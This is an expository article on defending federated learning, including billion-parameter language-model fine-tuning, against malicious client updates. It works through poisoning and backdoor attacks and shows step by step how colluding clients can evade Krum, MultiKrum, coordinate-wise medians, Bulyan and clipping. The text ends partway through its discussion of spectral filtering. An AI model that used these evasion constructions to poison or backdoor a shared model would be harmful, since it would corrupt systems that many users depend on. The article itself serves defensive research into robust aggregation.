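# Detecting malicious client updates in federated learning with billion-parameter models

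## Federated learning, client updates and what counts as an outlier

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Each owner, such as a phone or a hospital, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change. A central server combines the changes and sends the improved model out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed the method, with phones in mind, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google has since used it for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for credit-risk prediction.

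Federated learning is used so that the server never sees the clients' data, but this means the server can't observe the training either. Each client (the device or organisation that did the training) sends only an update, a list with one number for every parameter of the model, and a malicious client can put any numbers in that list. The server therefore has to judge clients by their updates, and the obvious approach is to look for updates that differ from the rest. This is hard when each update holds billions of numbers and only a few dozen arrive at a time, so much of the research concerns ways to reduce each update to a few numbers before comparing it with the others.

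### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure is called federated averaging. The server sends the current values of all the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to some or all of the clients. Each client then trains the model on its own data by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of examples, works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the model's error on that batch, makes the change and moves on to the next batch, often going through its whole dataset several times. The client then uploads its trained parameters to the server, which averages them across clients. The average is weighted by the number of training examples, so a client with 600 examples counts twice as much as a client with 300.

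Client i receives the parameters w and ends its training with wᵢ, so its update is uᵢ = wᵢ − w. If client i holds mᵢ of the M training examples in the round, the new model is w + Σ (mᵢ/M) uᵢ. McMahan and colleagues averaged the trained models instead, which gives the same result.

Federated averaging gives every client the same starting parameters in each round. When McMahan and colleagues instead trained two digit-recognition networks from different random starting points and averaged their parameters, the resulting network performed badly. When both networks started from the same point and trained on different data, the average did better on the full training set than either network alone. The shared starting point also makes updates comparable, because the thousandth number in every client's update refers to the same parameter, starting from the same value.

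### What one bad update can do

Suppose a model has a single parameter and five clients with equal weights. Four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which add up to 4. The fifth client is malicious. To make the average −20, it must bring the total to −100, so it sends −104. To make the average one million, it sends 4,999,996.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) gave a one-line proof of the general result in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. A single client can make the combined update equal any vector it chooses, for any number of parameters, as long as the weights are fixed and every client's weight is non-zero. (In computer science, a "Byzantine" machine is one that may send anything at all.) The proof assumes that the attacker knows what the honest clients sent, but the server would be little safer if the attacker had to guess. An attacker who guessed that the honest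 updates summed to 3 would send −103 and make the combined update −19.8.

### What attackers want and what they control

An untargeted attack, the crudest kind, aims to reduce the model's overall accuracy. It can still be hard to notice. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a handwriting model that reaches 85% accuracy without an attack and between 78% and 82% with one. A company that sees only the lower figure has no reason to think the model could have reached 85%.

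Some attackers want to change only chosen predictions, such as the labels of ten particular images. Others plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only on inputs with a property the attacker picked. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) gives the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds. The backdoor may work only when the attacker adds a small visual mark to the picture, or it may work on every green car without one. The survey classes both chosen predictions and backdoors as "targeted attacks", while Shejwalkar and colleagues keep them separate. Overall accuracy stays high under both kinds of attack, so the server learns very little by checking it.

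Attackers also differ in how much they control. In data poisoning, the client runs the prescribed training on corrupted data. The usual example is label flipping, where the attacker in a ten-class problem relabels class 0 as class 9, class 1 as class 8 and so on. In model poisoning, the attacker takes over the client's software and writes the update directly, which allows updates that no corrupted dataset could produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to x is always 0 or 1, though an attacker who writes the update can enter 50. Poisoned data can do harm only by changing the update, so a defence that copes with arbitrary updates also copes with poisoned data.

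A malicious client can easily combine control of its training data with control of the update it sends. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) describes a scaling attack in which the client first trains on data containing a backdoor. Averaging with honest updates would dilute the effect, so the client multiplies its update by a factor much larger than 1 before sending it. This uses the −104 trick to plant a backdoor, but it also makes the update very long, which the server can notice.

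### Different from what?

An outlier is an update that lies unusually far from the server's estimate of a normal update. Each way of making that estimate relies on its own assumption.

Most methods judge an update by comparing it with the others from the same round. Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, scores each update by summing its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of updates and f is the number of malicious clients the server wants to withstand. The server keeps the update with the lowest score. If the score included distances to all the updates, several colluding clients could send enormous vectors that drag the centre far away, and one more could place its update at the new centre and be selected. Krum needs 2f + 2 < n, which with 50 clients allows up to 23 malicious ones. The analysis also assumes that honest updates are independent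 draws from one distribution. Every method in this family relies on an honest majority, as *FedUP* (2025) notes, because honest updates become the outliers if most clients are malicious.

The server can instead compare a client with its own past. FLDetector, as described in *FedRecover* (2022), predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and flags a client whose updates fail to match the predictions over several rounds. This assumes that clients return often enough to have a history. In a system that samples a few thousand phones from hundreds of millions, the same phone may never appear twice. FLDetector also assumes that malicious clients are malicious from the start. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023), which proposes a rival method, argues that FLDetector cannot recognise the first bad update from a formerly honest client. Li, Guo and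 colleagues (2024), in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, describe an "on-off" attack that exploits this kind of weakness, in which a client behaves well until it has earned a good reputation, attacks for a while, then behaves well again. FLDetector can also fail when clients don't switch behaviour like this. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports many cases in which it could not identify malicious clients accurately, and attributes this to differences between honest clients' data.

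With a trusted reference, the server doesn't need a majority or a history. In FLTrust, the server collects a small clean dataset and trains on it in each round, as if it were a client. It then measures the cosine of the angle between each client's update and its own, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. The server sets negative values to zero and uses the result as the client's weight in the average. It also rescales every update to the length of its own. In the one-parameter example with a server update of 1.0, the malicious −104 points in the opposite direction and gets no weight. A malicious update of +96 would get full weight, but the server would first shrink it to 1.0.

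With fewer than 100 clean examples on the server, Cao and colleagues trained models that were as accurate under attack by 40% to 60% of the clients as models trained by ordinary federated averaging with no attack. No majority-based method can guarantee that result. However, the server's data must resemble the clients' data reasonably well, and people often choose federated learning because the server has no such data.

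All three comparisons also require the server to read individual updates, which secure aggregation (cryptography that reveals only their sum) prevents.

An outlying update is not necessarily malicious, since honest clients with different data will send different updates. *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (2022) draws attention to unreliable clients, honest participants with some low-quality data, whose updates can look malicious. Malicious updates can also look honest. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of attacks and defences, include a "mimic" attack in which malicious clients copy one honest client's update. No distance measure can distinguish the copies from the original, so that client's update counts several times and the other clients' updates count for less.

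### Removing a client and limiting its influence

If the server flags −104 as suspicious, it can remove that update and average the remaining four, which gives 1.0. Alternatively, it can keep the update and limit its effect. Norm bounding does this by setting a maximum length for every update and shrinking any that exceed it. With a maximum of 2, the −104 becomes −2 and the average is (4 − 2)/5 = 0.4.

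*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) uses centred clipping, which measures each client update's distance from the previous round's combined update instead of from zero. If the previous combined update was 1.0, the malicious client's update is 105 away. The server reduces that distance to 2, so the new combined update is 1.0 − 2/5 = 0.6.

The usual measure here is bias, the distance between the combined update and the average of the honest updates. Plain averaging had a bias of 21. Norm bounding reduces it to 0.6, centred clipping to 0.4 and removal to zero. All three methods are forms of "robust aggregation", since each limits how far malicious clients can move the result.

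Removal looks best in this example because the server removed the right client. If it removes an honest hospital with unusual patients, the model no longer learns from those patients' data. Limiting each client's influence does less harm in such cases, and the server doesn't have to decide who is malicious. But some bias remains, and an attacker who takes part in every round can push the model in the same direction each time. Limiting influence also doesn't identify the attacker, so a company that wants to expel them needs detection.

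### Principal components on five points

A suspicious update is obvious when the model has one parameter, but with two the server already has to choose a direction along which to compare the updates. Suppose five clients send the updates (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (6, 6), and the last is malicious. The average is (2, 2), and subtracting it from each update leaves the deviations (−1, −2), (−2, −1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (4, 4).

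The covariance matrix describes how these deviations spread. For two parameters, it is a 2 × 2 matrix. The diagonal holds each parameter's variance, or average squared deviation, which is 22/5 = 4.4 for both. The other two cells hold the average product of the two deviations, 20/5 = 4.0. A positive number there means that clients above average on one parameter tend to be above average on the other.

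Projecting the points onto a direction means measuring how far along that direction each one lies. For the horizontal direction, this distance is the first coordinate of each deviation, and the variance is 4.4. For the rising diagonal, it is the sum of the two coordinates divided by √2, which gives positions of −2.1, −2.1, −0.7, −0.7 and 5.7 and a variance of 8.4. No other direction gives a larger variance, so the diagonal is the leading direction, or first principal component. It is the eigenvector of the covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalue, which equals the variance of 8.4. Principal component analysis (PCA) describes each point by its position along the leading direction and, if one position is not enough, along the next few directions at right angles to it.

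Here one number per client is enough to identify the malicious update, which lies at 5.7 while all the others lie between -2.1 and 2.1. The falling diagonal would have been a poor choice because its variance is only 0.4 and the malicious update lies at exactly zero along it, closer to the average than any honest client's update.

Without the malicious update, the four honest updates have the same variance, 0.5, in every direction. The malicious update moves the average from (1, 1) to (2, 2) and adds variance along the same diagonal, which exposes it. This link between moving the average and adding variance is the main attraction of PCA as a detector. But a malicious update of (1, 1) would have added no variance, and honest clients with unusual data can add variance too.

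Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, drew the same kind of picture for real training runs, plotting gradients from randomly chosen steps along the first two principal components. The runs covered several attacks on image and language models. The poisoned gradients were clear outliers, much larger than the clean ones. They add that an attack might achieve its goal while biasing each step only a little, and that their defence would not cover such an attack.

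### The sizes in a realistic case

Suppose n = 50 clients fine-tune a language model with d = 7 billion parameters, and an attacker controls five of them, so the malicious fraction ε is 0.1. These clients are unlikely to be phones. At two bytes per parameter, each update is 14 GB, which would take nearly four hours to send at 1 MB per second, the upload speed McMahan and colleagues took as typical for phones. (Clients that train only a small correction to the model, as with LoRA, send far less.) Fifty organisations with good connections are more plausible. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe such federations as having 2 to 100 clients, all of which take part in every round.

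They also doubt that attackers will often write updates freely in such a setting, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain the software. Five compromised organisations out of fifty is therefore a demanding test for a defence rather than a forecast.

The larger of the two digit-recognition networks in McMahan and colleagues' first experiments had 1,663,370 parameters, so an update would take about 3.3 MB at the same two bytes per number. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the server receives 700 GB of updates in every round. It could store and read through that much data, but the covariance matrix is far larger. The matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, which gives 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. At two bytes each, they would take up 98 exabytes, 140 million times the size of the updates the matrix describes.

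## Why distances and coordinate checks lose power in high dimensions

The server can avoid the covariance matrix by comparing distances. Fifty updates form 1,225 pairs, and the server computes each pair's distance in one pass through the two updates, adding up squared differences. Checking each parameter separately takes even less computation, because the server only sorts 50 numbers at a time. But with 7 billion parameters, both checks miss attacks that would be obvious in a model with two parameters.

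### How far apart honest updates lie

Suppose every honest client sends the same underlying update plus noise that is independent in each coordinate, with standard deviation σ. The difference between two honest updates then has variance 2σ² in each coordinate, because both are noisy. Summing the squared differences over all d coordinates gives an expected squared distance of 2dσ², which Blanchard and colleagues also use in their analysis of Krum. The distance itself is about σ√(2d), or 118,000σ for 7 billion parameters.

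Almost every pair of honest updates is this far apart. If the noise is Gaussian, the distance varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of only about σ, because chance differences in individual coordinates largely cancel in a sum of 7 billion terms. In a model with only two parameters, by contrast, some honest updates would be close together and others far apart.

A malicious client can take an honest-looking update and add a shift of length Δ along one direction. By Pythagoras, its squared distance from an honest update becomes 2dσ² + Δ². Real clients differ, so the server has to tolerate some variation in distance, say 1%. A distance 1% longer has a square 2.01% larger, so the server accepts any shift with Δ² below 0.0201 × 2dσ². That allows Δ to be up to about 17,000σ.

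Five such clients out of 50 move the average by a tenth of that, or 1,700σ. Along the direction the attacker chose, the honest noise in an average of 50 updates is σ/√50, or about 0.14σ. This shift is therefore about 12,000 times larger than the noise, yet no distance has changed by more than 1%.

A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. If the server rejected any distance more than 5σ above the expected 118,000σ, it would still accept a shift of about 1,090σ, and five malicious clients could move the average by 109σ. That is nearly 800 times the honest noise in the average along that direction. The test would also work only if all honest clients had exactly the same amount of noise.

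Over all 7 billion coordinates, the honest noise in the average has a length of about 11,800σ, seven times that of the 1,700σ shift. But the noise points in a new random direction each round, while the attacker can repeat the same shift. Summed over rounds, the noise grows with the square root of the number of rounds and the repeated shift grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the two are equally long after about 50 rounds.

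### Krum and MultiKrum

Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its nearest neighbours, then keeps the update with the lowest score rather than applying a fixed distance limit. For n = 50 and f = 5, the sum covers 43 neighbours, so an honest update scores about 43 × 2dσ² = 86dσ².

Suppose the five malicious clients first train honestly on their own data and average their results, which cuts the noise variance from σ² to σ²/5. They then add a shift of 80,000σ in a direction of their choice, and all five send the resulting vector. Its squared distance from an honest update is 1.2dσ² plus the square of the shift, or about 2.11dσ², so it is 3% further from the honest updates than those updates are from each other. However, four of the malicious update's 43 nearest neighbours are identical copies at distance zero, so its score is 39 × 2.11dσ², or about 82dσ². This is lower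 than an honest update's score of 86dσ², so Krum selects a malicious update.

Plain averaging would have reduced the shift to 8,000σ. Krum uses a single update, so the model receives all 80,000σ.

Blanchard and colleagues also suggested MultiKrum, a variant that averages the m updates with the lowest scores. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) notes that practitioners prefer it to Krum and gives the first proof that it is robust. In this example, with m = 45, the server keeps all five malicious updates and drops five honest ones. The result moves by 5/45 of the shift, or 8,900σ, which is slightly more than under plain averaging.

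None of this contradicts the guarantee for Krum, which applies only when the honest updates agree closely enough. Blanchard and colleagues require the length of the true gradient (the update without noise) to exceed η√d·σ, where σ is the typical noise in one coordinate and η depends on the number of clients and attackers. For 50 clients and five attackers, η is about 12.6, so a typical coordinate of the true gradient would have to be 12.6 times its noise. Clients can reduce σ by training on more examples, since averaging over a batch divides the noise by the square root of the batch size. If the true value in each coordinate were a tenth of σ, they would need about 16,000 times as many examples to meet the condition. The condition is only sufficient, so Krum may still work in practice when it isn't met, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

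El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) identified the general weakness of distance checks in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*. A distance adds up disagreements over all coordinates, so the server can't tell from the total alone whether an update differs slightly everywhere, as honest updates do, or enormously in one place. Honest noise makes the normal distance grow with √d, where d is the number of coordinates, and an attacker can change a single coordinate by that much without exceeding the normal distance. They also argue that proving convergence is not enough, because neural network training can converge to many different solutions, some of them useless, and an attacker who can make changes this large can steer it towards a bad one.

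### The median and the trimmed mean

A server that examines each coordinate separately will catch an enormous value in one of them. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed two ways of doing this in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. For the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the 25th and 26th if there are 50 clients. For the trimmed mean, it discards a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest. With 50 clients and a 10% share, it drops the five highest and five lowest values and averages the other 40.

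Either rule makes a shift of 80,000σ in one coordinate almost harmless, so the attacker spreads the shift over all the coordinates instead. Suppose the attacker has a good estimate of the honest average and sends values 1σ away from it in every coordinate, above or below as the attack requires. If the noise is Gaussian, about one in six honest clients is further out on the same side in any given coordinate, so no single value looks suspicious.

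In a coordinate where the five malicious values are high, the median lies between the 25th and 26th of the 45 honest values, about 0.14σ above the 23rd, which would be the median without them. The trimmed mean moves by a similar amount. About seven honest values lie above the malicious ones, so the server discards five honest values at each end and keeps all the malicious values. Those five values of 1σ among the remaining 40 raise the average by 0.125σ.

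These errors are no larger than ordinary averaging noise, but the attacker chooses the sign of every one. An error of 0.14σ in each of d coordinates has a length of 0.14σ√d, or more than 11,000σ. The trimmed mean's error is about 10,500σ. Sending huge values would do more damage to the trimmed mean, because the server would trim the five malicious values along with the five lowest honest ones, leaving an average about 0.21σ too high.

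The same malicious update also passes a distance test. It has no noise of its own, so its squared distance from an honest update is dσ² from the honest client's noise plus dσ² from the shift. The total, 2dσ², equals the squared distance between two honest updates.

### From √ε to √(εd)

Gaussian noise helps the server because honest values are rarely far from the average. If the server knows only that the variance is σ², the unavoidable error in a single coordinate is of order σ√ε.

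With that variance, a share ε of the honest values could lie as far as σ/√ε from the average, because ε × (σ/√ε)² = σ². Together they would move the average by ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε. If a share ε of the values lies at that distance, the server can't determine whether they come from honest clients with unusual data or from an attacker. Dropping them if they are honest, or keeping them if they are malicious, causes an error of about σ√ε, which is about 0.32σ for ε = 0.1.

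The attacker can do this in every coordinate at once. Each coordinate contributes a squared error of about εσ², so the total over d coordinates is about εdσ². The length of the error is the square root of that total, σ√(εd), which is about 26,000σ in the running example.

A server that checks coordinates separately ignores the fact that the same five clients are off-centre in all of them. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) shows that if the server could find a combined update that agreed with a one-dimensional robust estimate along every direction, and honest variance were at most σ² in each, the total error would be of order σ√ε. This would remove the factor √d and reduce the error from 26,000σ to about 0.32σ, before constants and sampling error. Searching every direction is far too slow, so spectral filtering tries to get a similar result by finding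 the few directions that matter.

Yin and colleagues nevertheless call the median and trimmed mean "order-optimal", meaning that, under their assumptions, the error depends in the best possible way on the malicious fraction, the number of clients and the number of examples per client. Their headline rates leave out d, and they say that the dependence on d may not be optimal. Zhao and Wan (2023) state this dependence in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*. The part of the error bound due to the attacker grows with √d for the median and with d for the trimmed mean. Both are upper limits, and in the example above the trimmed mean's error grows only with √d.

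### The geometric median

The mean is the point that minimizes the sum of squared distances to the data. In one dimension, the median minimizes the sum of unsquared distances, and the geometric median extends this definition to vectors. It treats each update as a whole instead of handling each coordinate separately.

The server can compute the geometric median with Weiszfeld's algorithm. The algorithm starts from an estimate, such as the average of the updates, and measures each update's distance from it. It then takes a new average, weighting each update by one divided by its distance, and repeats the process from this new estimate. An update a million times further away than the others gets a millionth of their weight. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) uses a smoothed version of the algorithm. *FedSECA* (2024), which compares several aggregation rules, sets a minimum distance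 to prevent division by zero and stops after three iterations.

In high dimensions, the weights do little to separate malicious updates from honest ones. The honest updates all lie about σ√d = 84,000σ from their centre, and a malicious update at the same distance gets the same weight.

The balance of forces at the geometric median limits the damage. Every update pulls on the estimate with a force of one, whatever its distance, and the forces cancel. Five malicious updates in the same direction pull with a combined force of five, so each of the 45 honest updates has to supply a force of 1/9 in the opposite direction. Their noise is about 84,000σ long and almost perpendicular to that direction, so they supply this force only when the estimate has shifted by about a ninth of that length, or a little over 9,000σ.

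Sending the malicious updates further out in the same direction doesn't shift the geometric median any further, which is its advantage over plain averaging. But if they are 84,000σ from the centre, they shift the plain average by only 8,400σ, slightly less than they shift the geometric median. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) shows more generally that, with Gaussian noise, an attacker can force an error of order ε√d in the geometric median, in units of σ.

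### What Bulyan adds

El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed Bulyan, which combines whole-vector distances with coordinate checks. With n clients, f of them malicious, the server runs Krum repeatedly, setting aside the chosen update each time, until it has n − 2f updates. For each coordinate, it then averages the n − 4f selected values closest to their median. With 50 clients and five attackers, it selects 40 updates and averages 30 values for each parameter. Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so it can withstand up to 11 malicious clients out of 50, compared with 23 for Krum.

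Bulyan's second stage blocks the one-coordinate attack. Honest values outnumber malicious ones near the median, so a malicious value survives only if it is about as close to the median as honest values are. In El Mhamdi and colleagues' tests on small image classifiers, the attack succeeded against earlier rules but failed against Bulyan.

The Bulyan paper states the remaining error per coordinate as being of order σ/√d, where σ is the standard deviation of the whole update. Dividing by √d gives roughly the noise in a single coordinate, which the rest of this section calls σ, so the bound does not show that more parameters help the defender. In this section's notation, Bulyan limits the error in each coordinate to about 1σ, and errors of that size can still add up across 7 billion coordinates. Suppose the five malicious clients send values slightly less than 1σ from the centre in every coordinate,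 so that all five are among the 40 selected updates. Where their values are high, they raise the median by about 0.18σ, and the ten values furthest from it, which Bulyan discards, are then mostly low values from honest clients. The average of the other 30 is about 0.27σ too high, and errors of that size in every coordinate have a total length of about 22,000σ.

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, found that attacks designed for Krum also work on Bulyan. Against Krum, their attack pushed the model in the opposite direction to normal training and raised a digit classifier's error rate from 11% to 75%. They left Bulyan out of their main experiments because running Krum many times takes a lot of computation. This is less of a concern with 50 clients, because the updates don't change between selections and the server can compute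 the 1,225 distances once. For large models, the accumulation of small errors is a more serious problem than the computation.

### Why clipping leaves the direction unchanged

Norm clipping (norm bounding in the one-parameter example) shrinks every coordinate of an overlong update by the same factor, so its direction doesn't change. If the maximum length is C and a fraction ε of clients are malicious, they can contribute at most εC to the average, and they can aim all of it in one direction.

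The clipping threshold C is hard to choose because honest updates are long too, and most of their length is noise. Suppose the true update is 0.1σ in each coordinate. An honest update is still about 84,000σ long, while the true update is only 8,400σ long. If the server sets C at 84,000σ, a malicious client can send −1σ in every coordinate without being clipped. The honest 90% of clients contribute 0.09σ per coordinate on average and the malicious 10% contribute −0.1σ, so the expected update is −0.01σ per coordinate, which moves the model in the opposite direction to the true update.

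Lowering the clipping threshold C doesn't change the balance between honest and malicious updates. At C = 42,000σ, the server halves both, so the result still points backwards at half the size. Clipping stops a client from multiplying its update by a million, but it protects much less against an attacker whose update has a normal length.

### When updates vary in only a few directions

All these figures depend on the noise being independent and equal in size across coordinates. Honest updates might instead differ mainly along a few directions, because the clients are training the same model on related tasks. The factor √d would then greatly overstate the danger.

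Bareilles and colleagues measure robustness as the largest ratio any attack can produce between the squared bias and the honest updates' total variance (their average squared distance from their own mean). The formulas for the bounds below do not include the number of parameters. For 50 clients and five attackers, the ratio for Krum is between 1.14 and 6.56; *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gave an upper bound of 6.75. For MultiKrum with m = 45, it is between 0.5 and 2.62, and no rule can get below 0.125.

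The upper limit on MultiKrum's error depends on the dimension d through the total variance of honest updates. Independent noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate gives a total variance of dσ², so the limit is about 135,000σ. If honest updates varied by σ along only 20 directions and not at all along the others, the total variance would be 20σ² and the limit would be about 7σ. Lee and colleagues list error bounds with a factor of √d for the median, trimmed mean and geometric median because they measure error against the variance along the leading direction alone. The total variance can be anywhere from barely larger than that to d times as large.

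Work on the geometric median supports the same reading. *The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation* (2023) bounds its sampling error by the total variance, with no separate factor for the number of coordinates. *Nearly minimax robust estimator of the mean vector* (2022) gives a bound that grows with √k for data projected onto a k-dimensional subspace. That bound also contains the effective rank (the total variance divided by the variance along the leading direction), so the projection doesn't remove every effect of noise outside the subspace.

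The distance test changes just as much when honest updates vary in only 20 directions. Honest updates are then typically 6.3σ apart, and the distance varies by about σ from pair to pair, so the server would need a tolerance of nearly 50% to avoid rejecting honest clients. With that tolerance, the test would still accept a shift of only about 7σ, and five malicious clients could move the average by 0.7σ. That is five times the honest noise along the chosen direction, compared with 12,000 times before.

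A second objection, from Zhao and Wan, is that worst-case analysis tends to overestimate the damage, since a real attacker is unlikely to see every honest update and compute the best response. They add that the difference between their stronger and weaker models of the attacker is small when fewer than half the updates are malicious. The attack on Krum above also needed only the malicious clients' own data. Fang and colleagues point out that theoretical bounds can also underestimate the damage, because they usually omit constant factors, so an error 100 times larger may satisfy the same bound.

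Distances could remain informative if honest updates varied mainly along a few directions, but the noise along all the others would have to be extremely small. Suppose honest updates have standard deviation σ along 20 directions and only a thousandth of σ along each of the other 7 billion. The 20 directions contribute 20σ² to the total variance, while the rest contribute 7,000σ² and so account for almost all of the distance between two honest updates.

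## Spectral filtering and its cost

A server can avoid this problem by measuring the spread of updates along one direction at a time, which excludes noise along the other directions. In the attack where five of 50 clients add the same shift of 17,000σ, no distance grows by more than 1%. But the variance along the direction of the shift rises from σ² for the honest updates alone to about 25 million σ² when the malicious updates are included.

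The server doesn't know which direction the attacker chose, but it can look for the one along which the updates vary most. Spectral filtering removes or down-weights the updates that lie far out along this leading direction, finds the new leading direction and repeats. It stops when no direction has a suspiciously large variance. (The name comes from the spectrum of a matrix, meaning its set of eigenvalues.)

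### Why small variance keeps the average close

For this stopping rule to be safe, malicious updates that move the average far must also create a large variance along some direction. A short lemma shows that they do. If two sets of updates have a fraction 1 − ε of each set in common, and neither has a variance above σ² along any direction, their averages are at most 2σ√(ε/(1 − ε)) apart. This bound is about 2σ√ε for small ε and doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

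To prove this, let a be the average position of A along an arbitrary direction, c that of the shared updates and r that of the rest of A. The shared updates make up a fraction 1 − ε of A, so a = (1 − ε)c + εr and a − c = ε(r − c). The gap between the two groups' averages contributes ε(1 − ε)(r − c)² to the variance of A along this direction, which is at most σ². Therefore |r − c| ≤ σ/√(ε(1 − ε)), and |a − c| = ε|r − c| ≤ σ√(ε/(1 − ε)). The same argument applies to B, so the averages of A and B differ by at most 2σ√(ε/(1 − ε)) along this direction. This bound holds for every direction, including the one that runs from one average to the other, along which the difference is the full distance between them.

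In the running example, let A be all 50 updates and the shared ones be the 45 honest updates. With ε = 0.1, √(ε/(1 − ε)) is exactly 1/3. If the variance of the 50 updates is at most σ² along every direction, the bias is at most σ/3, whatever the five malicious clients sent. By comparison, checking each coordinate separately allowed an error of about 26,000σ. A server that accepts variances up to 9σ² still limits the bias to σ.

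The lemma also shows that removing a few honest clients changes the average little. If the server removes all five attackers and any five of the 45 honest clients, the average of the remaining 40 is at most 0.35σ from the average of all 45. Filtering relies on this bound because the server can't be sure which updates are malicious. In their survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Ilias Diakonikolas and Daniel Kane describe an older method that tried to remove only outliers and had an error that grew with the logarithm of the dimension.

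### The filtering algorithm

The server starts with all the updates and a limit on the variance it will accept. It then takes these steps:

1. Average the remaining updates.
2. Find the leading direction and the variance along it.
3. If that variance is within the limit, stop and return the average.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each update lies from the average along the leading direction, and square this distance to get the update's score.
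5. Remove each update with a probability equal to its score divided by the highest score, then go back to step 1.

For the five two-parameter updates in the earlier example, the variance along the leading direction is 8.4. The malicious update (6, 6) scores 32, two honest updates score 4.5 each, and the other two score 0.5 each. The server therefore removes the malicious update with certainty, each of the first two honest updates with 14% probability, and each of the other two with 1.6% probability. If the server removes only the malicious update, the remaining variance is 0.5 in every direction. With a variance limit of 1, it would then stop and return the correct average of (1, 1).

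Diakonikolas and Kane prove their general result for a version that protects honest clients further. It sets all but the εn highest scores to zero, so in this example, with ε = 0.2, only the malicious update could be removed.

The filter works because honest updates can't account for the excess variance. Their squared distances add up to roughly the total expected from the honest variance, so if the actual total is much larger, the rest must come from malicious updates. Diakonikolas and Kane show that when the variance is far enough above the honest level, malicious updates account for at least half of the total score. Each round then removes, on average, at least as many malicious updates as honest ones.

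The filter could still remove many honest updates by chance. The proof guarantees, with a probability of at least two-thirds, that a fraction 1 − 6ε of the honest sample remains when filtering ends. For 50 clients and ε = 0.1, this is only 20 honest updates, so the guarantee is much stronger for small ε.

Re-weighting avoids randomness. Each update starts with a weight of 1, and in step 5 it loses a share of its weight equal to its score divided by the highest score. In the five-point example, the weights become 0.86, 0.86, 0.98, 0.98 and 0. However, each round may eliminate only one update completely. To finish in fewer rounds, the server can instead draw one random number between zero and the highest score and remove every update that scores above it. Diakonikolas and Kane report that, on real datasets with planted outliers, randomised filtering usually needed only a few rounds.

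The server doesn't need random removal if it knows more about the honest updates. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) describes a filter that uses the fraction of honest updates expected to lie beyond a given distance along the leading direction. If far more updates than expected lie beyond that distance, the server removes every update beyond it. For Gaussian noise, such a filter reduces the error from order σ√ε to order σε√log(1/ε). Ignoring constants, the error at ε = 0.1 falls from 0.32σ to 0.15σ.

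The server has to find the leading direction again in every round because attackers can shift their updates along different directions. If three attackers use one direction and two use another at right angles to it, removing the three leaves the other two in place. Lee and colleagues raise a similar objection to Divide-and-Conquer, a related defence that looks for malicious updates only along the leading direction.

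### What the guarantee assumes

The size of the honest majority that filtering needs depends on the proof. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) give a bound for filtering that holds for any malicious fraction ε below 1/2. The bound contains the factor 1/(1 − 2ε), so it becomes useless as ε approaches 1/2. Their limit is 1/3 for No-Regret, a related method that re-weights the updates in small steps. Diakonikolas and Kane assume only that ε is "sufficiently small".

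The honest updates must have limited variance along every direction, even after the attacker or the filter removes some of them. Diakonikolas and Kane call a set of updates stable if removing any fraction ε of them barely changes their average or their variance along any direction. They show that a random sample is very likely to be stable if its size is of order d/ε or more. For the running example that means about 70 billion clients, so we need a separate argument to determine whether the leading direction is meaningful with 50 clients.

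To set the limit in step 3, the server must also know roughly how large the honest variance is. According to Lee and colleagues, implementations estimate this variance from clean updates, which the server may not have, and set the limit at about 4.5 to 9 times the estimate. If the server sets a high limit to protect honest clients, an attacker who knows the limit can stay just below it.

*Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) shows that a filter given ε but not the honest variance can achieve an error of the same order as one given both. The filter uses a different stopping condition and continues past the point where the usual filter would stop. The extra weight it removes is only of order ε, which by the lemma does little harm.

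Filtering removes the factor √d from the attacker's contribution to the error, but no aggregation rule can remove the noise that honest clients contribute to the average (about 11,800σ in the running example). Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same two parts, one that depends on the malicious fraction but not on d, and one that grows with √d even if every client is honest.

### Three ways to find the leading direction

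Step 2 accounts for almost all of the computation. The most direct approach is to form the covariance matrix and use a standard routine to find its eigenvectors. Each of the matrix's 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries is a sum of 50 products, so forming it takes about 2.5 × 10²¹ multiplications. A processor that performs 10¹⁵ multiplications per second would need four weeks to do this, and storing the matrix would take 98 exabytes. Finding all the eigenvectors takes on the order of d³ = 3.4 × 10²⁹ operations, or about 11 million years on the same processor.

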